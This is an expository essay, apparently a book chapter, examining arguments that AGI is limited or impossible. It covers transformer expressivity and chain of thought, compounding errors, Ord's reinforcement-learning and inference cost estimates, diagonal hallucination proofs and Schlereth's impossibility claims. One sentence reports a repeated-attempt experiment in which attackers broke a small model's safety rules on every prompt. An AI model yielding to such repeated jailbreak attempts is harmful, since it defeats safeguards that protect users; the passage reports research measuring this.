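Theorists who studied the effect of chain of thought more precisely found that operation counts are a poor guide to what one pass can do. A transformer performs many operations in parallel but has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits. The relevant class is TC⁰, the set of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of simple gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

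Multiplying matrices of whole numbers is in TC⁰, because a circuit can compute every entry of the product in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. So a transformer with long enough vectors could, in principle, multiply matrices without any chain of thought.

Suppose someone shuffles five different cups by swapping two at a time, and a prompt lists the swaps. Finding the final order takes one simple update per swap, far fewer operations than multiplying matrices. Yet under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) calls such problems "inherently serial", meaning that without a chain of thought, a transformer would need more layers to solve longer ones.

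With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these intermediate tokens add to what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
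|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that takes a Turing machine about n steps, and none that takes much more than n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by producing one token per step. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, and each one records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the previous moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

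Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention and slightly modified another part of the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited intermediate tokens. A real model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, so it would have to store intermediate results elsewhere during a very long computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that training won't necessarily find a procedure just because a transformer can express it, and that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

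The limits on a single pass are partly conjectural. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so transformers might be able to solve every problem in P without intermediate tokens, though few expect this. Lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought may be more useful for a resource-growth argument. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work that derives such bounds for several common algorithmic problems. These bounds show how the minimum number of tokens grows with the size of a problem, but the argument would also need that growth to be steep and the problem to matter for AGI.

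Some limits on transformers remain even with unlimited context and computing time. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proves that the maximum length of the sequences a transformer can output grows only in proportion to the length of its prompt. Past a threshold length, the share of sequences that any prompt can produce falls exponentially with length. These results help explain why models suddenly fail to copy long strings. But nearly all long sequences are random gibberish, so being unable to produce most of them may not matter much for AGI.

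### Combining two facts

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) has a narrower result than Sikka and Sikka's paper but a much better proof. The result concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, then ask for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires finding John's mother and then looking up her profession.

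They proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of attention heads (parts of the layer that each combine information from the whole prompt), d is the number of values each head produces, and p is the number of bits per value. If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers incorrectly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible functions and queries.

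The proof treats the layer as a conversation between people who each know part of the prompt:

1. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows every woman's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other.
2. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to cover the profession of every woman on the list.
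3. If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and distinguishing between them takes n log₂ n bits.
4. In a single layer, the part of the prompt that Faye knows contributes only H(d + 1)p bits to the answer. If that is too few, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one is correct.

With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, the message has 66,048 bits, which is enough for about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. The result doesn't depend on any conjecture about P and NP, and it applies at a realistic size. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to single layers of state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

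Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not hold for multiple layers, and today's language models have dozens. One layer can find John's mother, and a later layer can look up her profession. A chain of thought also helps, since the model can write "Helen" and continue from there. They prove that one layer may still need a long chain to compose functions many times, with a number of tokens that grows at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp). They also show that, if certain conjectures about memory are true, multi-layer transformers without a chain of thought cannot solve several basic reasoning problems when the inputs are large enough. They describe complexity results like these as "mere warnings".

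Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, later proved a result for more than one layer without relying on an unproven conjecture. A transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. With the same heads, values and bits as before, Hdp is 65,536, so for two layers the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10¹²³³ tokens, far longer than anyone could write. The proof matters to theorists because it shows that depth makes a difference. Chen and colleagues also show that one extra layer makes the task easy, as does a chain of thought with L steps.

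### Errors that accumulate

If chains of thought overcome the limits of a single pass, their reliability matters. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate text one token at a time are bound to go wrong over long outputs. If each step has a probability e of introducing an error, the probability of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
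|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The engineer Utkarsh Kanwat has applied the same arithmetic to agents. Jacobs, in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, reports that Kanwat considers long autonomous workflows unfeasible because commercial systems need to be at least 99.9% reliable. A 100-step workflow would meet that standard only if each step failed no more than about once in 100,000 times.

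The arithmetic is right, but the probability of success falls exponentially with task length only if the error rate stays fixed. To have a 50% chance of completing a task of length n, a model needs an error rate of about 0.69/n, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower. If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, the compute required grows polynomially with the length of the task, though it could still be too expensive if the exponent is small. The formula can't be used to predict how quickly error rates will fall, and the length of tasks that models can complete has risen steeply in recent years.

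The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Peng and colleagues suggest that wrong tokens are more likely when the prompt is ambiguous or the task is rare. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts.

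The most important assumption is that an error can't be corrected. People also make mistakes, and they complete long projects because they notice many of them and correct them. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps, its success rate over 100 steps is 37%. If a check catches 90% of those errors and the model redoes those steps, the success rate rises to about 90%. This requires running the checks and repeating about one step.

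The frequency of checks can matter more than the accuracy of each step. If a model has a 1% error rate per step and a reliable check is available only at the end of a 1,000-step task, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. With a reliable check after every 100 steps, it repeats only the section that failed. Each section takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. Regular checks make the number of steps grow linearly with the length of the task instead of exponentially.

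As with synthetic data, correcting errors depends on a reliable check, which is easiest to have in mathematics and coding. A model that reviews its own reasoning may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, and further attempts don't help if it makes the same mistake every time. If 0.5% of steps contain an error that the model repeats on every attempt, its success rate over 100 steps can't exceed 61%, however many times it tries. Where no quick and reliable check exists, a model would need a low error rate to begin with.

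## The argument from the cost of reinforcement learning and inference

Chains of thought, checks and repeated attempts all use computation during inference, when a trained model is run. Since late 2024, developers have spent much more on inference, and on reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards a model for answers a program can verify. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in a series of essays that both become expensive very quickly. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) presents them as successors to scaling pre-training, which he thinks has stalled.

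### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One chart plotted accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plotted it against the compute used for inference. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

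Ord discussed such charts for the research organisation Forethought in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis means that equal gains need exponentially growing inputs, whereas on the more familiar logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, it means exponential progress. In the inference chart, 100 times as much compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. If a score of 20% cost $1, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

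Ord calls exponential cost a sign of brute force, though he notes that refined methods can have it too. Running a model many times and keeping the best answer produces a similar line on the charts. He guesses that o1 does better than this repeated sampling, but one can't tell from the charts alone.

Ord's main example is o3, o1's successor, on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88% at about $3,000 a task, while an untrained person would do the same task for about $3. Ord expected costs to fall by a factor of about four a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in five years. Ord (2025) reported in April that the benchmark's organisers had raised their estimate for a cheaper version of o3 from $20 to $200 a task, which presumably put the expensive one at $30,000.

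The price then fell much faster than he had expected. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 98% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. Progress on one well-known benchmark may not be typical, but it shows that a seemingly prohibitive cost can become trivial quickly.

### How much reinforcement learning buys

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart, covering the training of both o1 and o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

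He then estimates how much RL it would take to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last.
2. Two earlier studies estimated that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference.
3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a millionfold increase in RL.

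RL has still improved models for relatively little extra compute so far, because developers started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, RL for o1 used 1% as much compute as pre-training, and a tenfold increase for o3 brought that to 10%. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and further increases multiply it by nearly as much as they multiply RL.

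RL also raises the cost of using a model, because much of its benefit comes from teaching the model to make good use of longer chains of thought. Ord (2025) attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to longer reasoning, and the rest to better answers at a fixed length. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every query.

These estimates rely heavily on a few charts from one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. The second objection is only partly right, because the November version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a chart with relative compute marked, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100, though the absolute amounts remain secret.

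Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under a newer RL method as under GRPO, an older one, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a tiny part of the cost.

Ord at first linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in RL's rewards. He estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* (2025), a forum copy of the essay, pointed out that a constant disadvantage would shift the line sideways without making it shallower. Ord accepted this and agreed with the commenter's suggestion that the slope is shallow partly because answers get longer during training. In one published training run, the model's answers grew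 steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, though developers might avoid some of the loss by controlling the length of answers.

### Five years of the world's electricity

Ord illustrates a millionfold increase using xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs (the chips used for training). To scale up that much, xAI would have to replace each GPU with five data centres the size of the original, then use five years of the world's electricity production to train the model. Ord concludes that RL alone can't feasibly deliver even one more GPT-sized jump.

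This illustration is the first premise of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that AGI before 2033 is extremely unlikely. According to the argument, repeating the RL scale-up so far is "physically impossible", and users might not notice the resulting improvement. The second claim contradicts Ord's estimate that a millionfold increase would produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

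Ord does not give the power use or length of training behind his figure, but we can work backwards from it. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or 155,000 TWh in five years. Dividing by a million leaves 0.155 TWh for the original run. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment, 200,000 GPUs would use that much in 23 days.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
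|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the original run | 200,000 | Reported by xAI |
| Power per GPU | 1.4 kilowatts | Typical for chips of that generation |
| Length of the run | 23 days | Implied by Ord's total |
| Size of the step | 1,000,000 times | Estimated from benchmark charts |
| Operations per unit of electricity | No improvement | Assumed |
| Gain from each unit of RL compute | No improvement | Assumed |

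The first three factors could change the answer by several times. A three-month run would raise the total to about 20 years of world generation. But if RL was only half of Grok 4's training compute, a millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 500,000. Hardware matters more over time, since chips that do ten times as many operations per unit of electricity would cut the five years to six months.

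The slope matters most, because an error in it becomes an error in an exponent. Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same gain. The commenter who questioned his explanation guessed that the ratio would be between 1.5 and 2.

| Factors of ten, relative to pre-training | RL increase for a GPT-sized jump | Electricity | Share of a year's world generation |
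|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 1,000,000 times | 155,000 TWh | 500% |
| 2 times as many | 10,000 times | 1,550 TWh | 5% |
| 1.5 times as many | 1,000 times | 155 TWh | 0.5% |

Doubling the slope of the RL line, as the newer method did in Epoch AI's example, would also give the figures in the last row. Spread over a year, the run in that row would need about 13 million GPUs of the same kind, drawing 18 gigawatts. It would be enormously expensive, but it would not need more electricity than the world produces.

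The first row is unaffordable with the chips, power stations and training methods of 2025, but even it is not physically impossible, since the Earth receives more energy than that from the Sun in an hour. The target of "as much again" is also arbitrary. The first scale-up was a millionfold because it started from almost nothing. If the earliest RL runs had been ten times larger, repeating the scale-up would mean a factor of 100,000, but AGI would be just as far away.

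### Repeated attempts

A developer can also spend inference compute by running a model many times on the same problem and keeping any answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially as k grows. If p is 1%, every 69 further attempts halve it. But the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to p. The table assumes that each attempt costs 10 cents and that checking is free.

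| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance of solving the problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $0.40 |
| 1% | 230 | $23 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | $2,300 |
| 0.0001% | 2.3 million | $230,000 |

Benchmarks contain many problems of varying difficulty, and their averages behave differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed an experiment in which the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Across all the problems, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power law, k⁻ᵇ. (That quantity nearly equals the average failure rate once failures are rare.)

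The hardest problems account for the difference. After a few hundred attempts, the model has almost certainly solved every problem with a success rate above a few per cent, and the remaining problems are mostly ones it almost never gets right. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. They also proved the converse under mild conditions.

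For example, suppose the share of problems with a success rate below p is p^0.3. Then a quarter of the problems have a rate below 1%, and 1.6% have a rate below one in a million. The average success rate on a first attempt is 23%. The next table compares this mixture with a set of problems that all have a 23% success rate.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, if all problems are equally hard | Unsolved, in the mixture |
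|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | Less than one in a billion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 5.7% |

In the mixture, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. At 10 cents per attempt, cutting that share from 5.7% to about 2.8% would raise the cost per problem from $1,000 to $10,000.

The required number of attempts rises steeply under this power law, but the law describes a fixed model making independent attempts. Training that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the number of attempts needed a thousandfold. The power law also depends on the mixture of problems. In a related experiment on getting models to break their safety rules, attackers succeeded against one small model on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. Because there was no tail of nearly impossible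 prompts, the attackers' average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

### The price of a fixed capability

Ord mostly uses the costs of the best models at their release, and Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them with less computation, and chips also improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

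Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having a model do a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. A thousandfold reduction would take between three and a little over four years.

The price of a given level of ability may not keep falling. Epoch AI suspects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them. Models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate how much the cost of useful work has fallen. Falling prices for existing abilities don't by themselves show that future abilities will be affordable, but they do make a high price at release weak evidence of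 a permanent barrier.

### The price of a completed task

Newer models also attempt longer tasks, which would cost more if people did them. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) therefore divides a model's cost for a task by the hours a person would need, which gives an "hourly" rate. He uses data from METR, an organisation that measures models by the length, in human working time, of the software tasks they complete with a 50% success rate.

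A human engineer in these data costs about $120 an hour. Each model cost less at its most economical task length, from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose sharply as the models neared the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

Those rates are per attempt, and half of the attempts at the limit fail. Each GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour task costs about $240, the same as the engineer. With a 50% average success rate, a completed task takes at least two attempts on average, so it costs at least $480 even if checking is free. The average cost is higher if some tasks are much harder than others, for the same reason as in repeated sampling.

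Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially as models take on longer tasks. He had few models to compare, and he suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates several times too high. Epoch AI adds that he included only models that were the best available at release, so his comparison can't show how much cheaper the same work became later. The price of a fixed task can therefore fall even while the hourly rate for the longest tasks models can complete rises.

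A commenter in the forum discussion argued that models able to do longer and more complex work would be worth far more to their users. Ord replied that most consumers were unlikely to pay much more than $10 a day, compared with about $1 a day for a typical subscription. If a GPT-sized jump takes 1,000 times as much inference, it would cost them $1,000 a day at current prices. He expected efficiency to improve about threefold a year, so offsetting a thousandfold increase would take about six years. He found much higher prices more plausible for some industrial uses, such as coding, but remained sceptical.

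### Ord's own conclusion

Ord's conclusion is weaker than the claim that others have built on his electricity figure. His main claim is that adding compute will contribute less to progress than it has, unless someone finds a new way to scale or a breakthrough rescues an existing one. He told the same commenter that he also expects AI progress to slow, but he leaves open whether other factors will speed it up, such as AI systems improving themselves, or slow it down, such as a loss of funding.

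Ord ended his October essay by suggesting that "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. When the commenter objected, Ord agreed that the sentence was stronger than he had intended, and he changed it to "we may be losing" in the November version. In that version he also allows for another jump or two in reasoning from 10 or 100 times as much RL, whereas in October he mentioned only one jump, from a tenfold increase.

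Ord doesn't estimate how much more scaling AGI would take. He said in the discussion that inference costs would have little impact if the remaining increase were a hundredfold, but would matter much more if it were a thousandfold or a millionfold.

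## Proofs that no amount of computation would be enough

Ord's argument concerns what people can afford. Others make the stronger claim that even unlimited computation would not make language models fully reliable, or would not produce AGI.

### A task built to defeat every model

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, set out to prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, which here means giving any answer other than the correct one. They cite earlier papers by Xu and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues for the same conclusion. The proof is diagonal:

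1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Define a task f by running each model on the input with the same number and declaring some other answer to be correct.
3. Model h₀ is then wrong about s₀, model h₁ is wrong about s₁, and every other model is wrong about at least one input.

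With yes-or-no answers, the beginning of the list might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h₀ | yes | no | yes |
| Model h₁ | no | no | yes |
| Model h₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer, f | no | yes | no |

The theorem holds for any collection of models that a program can list, such as all programs that run in polynomial time. A model's design, size and training make no difference. Using a second model to correct the first doesn't help either, because the second is also on the list.

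The theorem shows that for every list of models, there is some task on which they all err. But the task it constructs, f, is of no practical interest, because its answers mean nothing beyond contradicting the models' outputs. An argument against AGI would have to show that the models all err on tasks people care about. For example, the chemical symbol for gold doesn't depend on any model's output, so the proof doesn't rule out a model getting it right. Guerzhoy found a similar gap in the AI-by-Learning theorem, whose learner must handle every source of data.

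A computer program can compute f by running the right model and changing its answer, so only the programs on the list are guaranteed to get f wrong. If the list contains every polynomial-time program, the program for f takes longer than polynomial time. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a correct answer defined outside the listed models.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

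According to a second theorem in the same paper, some task makes every model err infinitely often. The formula for choosing which model to contradict at input k is k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so the proof as printed establishes only one error per model. The proof is easy to repair by contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to each model infinitely often.

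Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the theorem is compatible with any error rate above zero, and even with a rate that approaches zero as the list of inputs gets longer. For example, a model that was wrong only about inputs number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only 12 of them would be among the first trillion inputs.

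Mohsin and colleagues' third theorem uses the halting problem, which wasn't invented to defeat the models. The task is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues add that people do ask whether a loop will end.

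This is a better example, but it still doesn't give an error rate for the programs people write. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million characters, so a table with the right answer for each exists, though nobody knows how to fill it in. A language model can read only prompts of limited length, and the errors the theorem guarantees may all be on programs too long for it to read.

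Another of their results uses the counting argument that applies to lookup tables to show that a model of fixed size can't perform most possible tasks. Nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers, and a larger model could store more of them.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Mohsin and colleagues' conclusion depends on counting a refusal to answer as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. It describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

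The diagonal proof doesn't work on this system if "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. Its second step needs a correct answer that makes the model's reply false, and no choice of f makes "I don't know" false. The proof still establishes a weaker theorem, that no model on the list can answer every question correctly. Mohsin and colleagues write in their discussion of the halting problem that refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, but their theorem allows only the outputs 0 and 1. If abstaining is allowed, a program can run the code it has to judge for up to a billion steps, report that the code halts if it does, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It will leave many questions open but never make a false claim.

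A system that always abstains is useless, so a system should be judged by how many useful questions it can answer at an acceptable error rate. The diagonal proof can't be used to estimate this. Kalai and colleagues do derive a minimum error rate for questions about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

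That bound assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true. Pretraining encourages calibration, but further training can change the model's behaviour and teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

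People don't know most strangers' birthdays either. Unavoidable ignorance of this kind counts against AGI only if AGI has to know everything.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

In a series of preprints that began in 2025, Max Schlereth argues that AGI itself is mathematically impossible because of what he calls the Infinite Choice Barrier. He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, without human guidance.

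The theorem concerns a program π that always gives an answer. For each problem x in a set X, Φ(x) is the best possible answer, and a loss function measures how far the program's answer is from it. The claim is that for any ε > 0, some x in X satisfies

Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε

X is a set of problems that no program can list. Schlereth has in mind decisions where the relevant context keeps expanding, nothing determines when to stop deliberating, and the choice may redefine what counts as success. His examples include replacing Newton's absolute time with Einstein's relative time and deciding how to answer one's wife when she asks about her weight.

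The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The argument is that being nearly optimal on all of X is such a property, so no program can be nearly optimal.

That doesn't follow. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it doubles any number it receives, but writing a program that doubles numbers is easy. Rice's theorem also requires that at least one program have the property, so using it here assumes that some program is nearly optimal on X, which contradicts the conclusion. In a later part of the series, Schlereth (2025) uses Rice's theorem to argue more narrowly that a system can't decide from within whether its own conceptual frame is adequate. Even if this is true, the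 system could have an adequate frame, or find one by trying several and comparing their predictions.

His announcement of the first preprint, *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (posted as mmschlereth, 2025), also lists theorems on "Semantic Closure" and on the inability of algorithms to invent new frames. The reasoning is that a system with a fixed, finite set of symbols can't express a concept that needs a symbol outside the set. But a system can combine its symbols to express new concepts. Einstein explained relative time with the same alphabet physicists had used to write about absolute time, and two symbols are enough to encode every book in a library.

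### Can information raise uncertainty?

In June 2025, Schlereth presented a sequel, *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, on the discussion site Hacker News under the user name ICBTheory. He claims that in some decision spaces, more information makes a system more uncertain, so the system never reaches an answer. These spaces are heavy-tailed (or fat-tailed), which he specifies as α ≤ 1.

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an outcome. It is a standard mathematical result that some distributions have infinite entropy. One example gives each whole number n from 2 upwards a probability proportional to 1/(n(log n)²). These terms have a finite sum, so the distribution is valid, but its entropy is infinite.

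A heavy tail alone doesn't make entropy infinite. In the usual notation, the probability that an outcome exceeds x falls as x^(−α), and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. For example, a random number that equals each positive integer n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)) has an α of 1 and an infinite mean, but its entropy is just under 3 bits. The entropy is finite for every positive α. Some authors instead use α for how fast the probabilities themselves fall, as n^(−α). In that notation, α ≤ 1 doesn't give a probability distribution, because the probabilities would add up to infinity.

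An infinite mean makes forecasting harder because the average of past outcomes never converges. A forecaster can still estimate the median, or the chance that a loss will exceed a given size.

One commenter objected that entropy measures statistical uncertainty and has nothing to do with whether someone can invent a new conceptual frame, so the link between them is a metaphor. Schlereth agreed that information lowers uncertainty when the set of possible outcomes is fixed. (In Shannon's theory it does so on average, though a particular message can raise uncertainty.) But he replied that his proof covers "semantic spaces" whose set of symbols is unstable.

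Learning more can increase uncertainty. A detective with two equally likely suspects has 1 bit of uncertainty, and discovering six more equally likely suspects raises it to 3 bits, but the case may still be solvable. Schlereth's argument works only if uncertainty keeps rising for every program, whatever it learns. He refers critics to formal proofs in an appendix and has since published a version that he describes as machine-verified. Machine verification can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe thinking.

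Another commenter, ben_w, pointed out that the preprint describes an AI endlessly analysing the question about weight, whereas ChatGPT just answers it. Schlereth said the example was stylised and represented a class of decisions. But any program can have a time limit and give the best answer it has found by then, much as people do. Schlereth also sees support in the Apple study in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles. Those puzzles have fixed rules and known solution methods, so they aren't the kind of problem his theorem is about.

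### Does the proof also rule out people?

The first commenter on Schlereth's sequel argued that some sort of general intelligence must be possible because he felt generally intelligent himself. His objection can be used to test any impossibility proof. If the proof assumes only that a system is finite, or that a computer could in principle simulate it, then it also applies to any human brain that meets the same condition. Then either people don't have general intelligence in the proof's sense, brains don't meet the condition, or the proof is wrong.

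The diagonal proof also applies to any person a computer could simulate. That person's answers can go on the proof's list, and the proof then shows that the person errs somewhere. People do make mistakes, so being wrong somewhere is compatible with human-level intelligence.

The test is harder for Schlereth because he defines AGI by human performance. When a commenter compared his argument with Penrose's, he replied that his relies only on computability and information theory and makes no claims about consciousness or quantum physics. But when another commenter asked why the proof doesn't apply to humans, who obey the same physical laws as computers, Schlereth answered that those laws "obviously allow more than algorithmic cognition", which is a claim about physics that his mathematics doesn't prove.

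His evidence is that people do change frames, as Einstein did. Einstein's example would show that brains aren't algorithmic if no algorithm could make such a change, but that is what the proof was supposed to establish. As far as anyone knows, a large enough computer could simulate the physical processes in a brain, although nobody has come close to doing it and there is no proof that a simulation would capture everything that matters.

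### Minds that are not machines

Some people reject the computational view of the mind from the start, and the human comparison has no force against them. Landgrebe and Smith take this position in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes their view that the brain and the "human mind-body continuum" are not machines of any kind. He reconstructs their main argument roughly as follows:

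1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

They say, for instance, that complex systems are non-ergodic, so averaging over time and space loses information, and non-Markovian, so what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. They also argue that language has no fixed distribution from which developers could draw adequate training data.

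Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most a practical impossibility with present methods. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any "known type of mathematical model", but they offer no proof that other types can't exist. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority a book by Thurner and colleagues that describes complex systems as algorithmic.

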